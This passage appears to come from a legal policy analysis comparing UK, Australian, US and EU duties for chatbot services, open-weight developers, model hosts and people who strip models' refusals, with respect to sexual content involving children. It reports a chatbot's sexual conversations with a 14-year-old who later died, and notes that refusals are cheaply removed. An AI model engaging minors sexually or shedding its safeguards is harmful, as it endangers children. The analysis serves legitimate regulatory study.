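Section 230 defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. On a natural reading, a company whose model writes a sexual scene is at least partly responsible for that scene, so the law does not protect the company. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, take this view. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the point.

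Companies can argue that a chatbot is a neutral tool that rearranges other people's words at a user's request. This argument is stronger for a search summary that closely follows its sources than for a new scene written by the chatbot. It is somewhat plausible when the user wrote the character, supplied the plot and chose the model. A court might then protect the service from liability for the character's description but not for the chatbot's replies.

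#### California's law and two federal bills

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, regardless of the company's size. Operators need a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

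As enacted in October 2025, the law's sexual content rules apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives operators an incentive not to ask users' ages. The rules also cover only what minors see, so they do not apply to an adult who role-plays with a child character.

The GUARD Act, a separate federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to design, develop or provide a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it risks drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The words "design" and "develop" might cover an open-weight developer, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew of that risk or recklessly ignored it.

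The STOP CSAM Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2025, would let victims sue online services that host CSAM or help people exploit children, and would remove Section 230 as a defence to those claims. Critics fear that it would discourage services from encrypting private messages. The bill would do little about text-only role-play, because it concerns real victims and visual material. It will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

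#### Civil suits

The best-known civil case began in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI's owner and Google. The boy had killed himself after months of chatbot conversations, some of them sexual. In May 2025 the trial judge let most of the claims proceed, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

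That last point matters to developers because a language model is the main component of any chatbot. But Google had a much closer relationship with Character.AI than an open-weight developer has with an unknown company that downloads its model. The companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't show that the claim would succeed at trial.

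Civil suits also need a plaintiff. A child harmed by a chatbot can sue, as can someone whose face appears in a generated abuse image, but nobody has an obvious claim when an adult privately writes about an invented child. Even when someone can sue, a small operator may have no money to pay damages.

### How EU rules divide a chatbot

The Digital Services Act covers companies that store or distribute other people's content. A companion service that publishes users' characters must let people report illegal ones and must act on those reports. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from many of the further duties on online platforms, including the main one on protecting minors. Most of the small operators described earlier would qualify for this exemption.

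The Act does not fit chatbot conversations well. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings extra duties and possible fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this designation covers ChatGPT when it retrieves information, but not most of its conversation. The Commission could have called it a platform, but platforms have legal protection for content that other people supply, so that label would have implied that a chatbot's replies come from someone else. American lawyers disagree about whether they do under Section 230.

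The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the weights are freely available under an open licence, the developer can skip most of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

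These duties mostly don't apply to people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to expand the AI Act's list of banned practices. The new ban covers AI systems sold or supplied for the purpose of generating CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images, and systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent this. The operator of a companion app that generates pictures could therefore break the rule simply by having no filter. The ban probably doesn't cover written role-play, because EU law defines CSAM as visual material. The agreement gave companies until 2 December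 2026 to comply.

### Should people who release weights have duties?

Only the developer can affect every copy of a model, and only before release. The developer also tends to have more money and expertise than the people who use the model later, and regulators can find it more easily than they can find thousands of hobbyists. Unless required to, a developer has little reason to look for a problem that it would then have to fix.

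Baroness Kidron and other members of the House of Lords proposed a broader duty in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess whether people could use those services to create abuse images. Services regulated by Ofcom would have had two working days to report any risk they found. Even so, the amendment might not have covered a developer that only publishes weights and offers no online service.

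There are good arguments against such duties. They might achieve little, because people can easily remove refusals and many uncensored models are already in circulation. The burden would fall mainly on developers who obey the law, such as the universities behind Apertus, while anonymous modifiers would ignore the duties. If the legal risk led developers to stop releasing weights, legitimate users would lose more than abusers.

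These objections are convincing against making a developer liable for everything strangers do with its model. They are much weaker against requiring the developer to remove CSAM from its training data, test the model by lawful means and publish the results, all of which it can do before release. The case for these duties is strongest for image and video models, because most countries ban at least some of the output.

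For text, a duty on operators would probably prevent more abuse per pound spent. An operator can block a scene no matter who trained the model or removed its refusals. The duty would not cover people who run a model at home, because no operator is involved.

### Who has which duties?

The table summarises the regulatory duties most relevant to sexual content about children. It leaves out criminal offences, which apply in addition.

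| Actor | UK | Australia | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that only releases weights | None; the planned rules cover internet services | Must follow the terms of a regulated host | No general federal duty; possible civil claims | Training-data summary and copyright policy; more for the most powerful models |
| Person who removes refusals | None unless they also run a service | Must follow the terms of a regulated host | No general federal duty | Usually none under the rules for general-purpose models |
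| Model host | Probably user-to-user duties for uploads | Must set and enforce terms against misuse | Must report CSAM it knows about | Must act on reports of illegal content |
| Inference provider | Usually none now; may come under the new regulations | May be covered as a generative AI service | Must report CSAM it knows about | The ban on systems that generate abuse images may apply |
| Companion service | Depends on sharing, search and pornography; new regulations due in 2027 | Must address abuse material, including text, and keep sexual content from children | Must report CSAM it knows about; California protects known minors | Must disclose that it is AI, act on reports about hosted content and prevent abuse images |

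### A developer abroad whose users bring their own model

Suppose someone living outside all four jurisdictions runs a companion app with customers in each of them. The app stores characters and conversations, and users can publish their characters. It has no model of its own, so users connect one that they run at home or access through an inference provider. One customer connects an uncensored model and role-plays the abuse of an invented 12-year-old, in text only.

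Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the public gallery makes the app a user-to-user service. The developer is covered even if he lives abroad, provided that people in the UK can use the app and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. He would have to assess the risk of illegal content and deal with abusive characters in the gallery. His duties for the private chat are much less clear. If he removed the gallery and all other sharing, the Act as it stands would probably not apply.

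The planned regulations might not cover an app that relies on someone else's model, because its developer could argue that the app itself can't generate anything. This argument is strongest when the model runs on the customer's own computer. Ministers could address it by covering any service that lets users chat with a connected model, whoever supplies the model. This would be fair, because the developer stores the conversations and can check them.

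Australia's standard covers text, but eSafety would still have to show that the app itself, and not just the model it connects to, is a generative AI service or falls into another regulated category. In the United States, the developer would have no duty to report the chat, because it contains no CSAM and no real child. California's law protects users he knows to be minors, and this customer is an adult. Section 230 might also protect him better than it protects a company that runs its own model, because he could argue that the customer and the model's supplier created all the content. In the EU, he would have to act on reports about public characters, but the new ban would probably not apply to a text-only chat.

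If the customer connects the model through an inference provider, the provider also receives every message and could stop the role-play. If the model runs on the customer's own computer, the developer is the only business that can see the conversation, and none of the four jurisdictions clearly requires him to check it.

Where the app's operator does have duties, Ofcom could have difficulty collecting a fine from him. As Woodhouse explains, Ofcom can instead ask a court to order other companies to withdraw their services or block access to the app. That could cut off payments from his British customers even if he never responds to Ofcom. He could also avoid the rules by blocking visitors from the UK, which would leave the app unchanged for everyone else.
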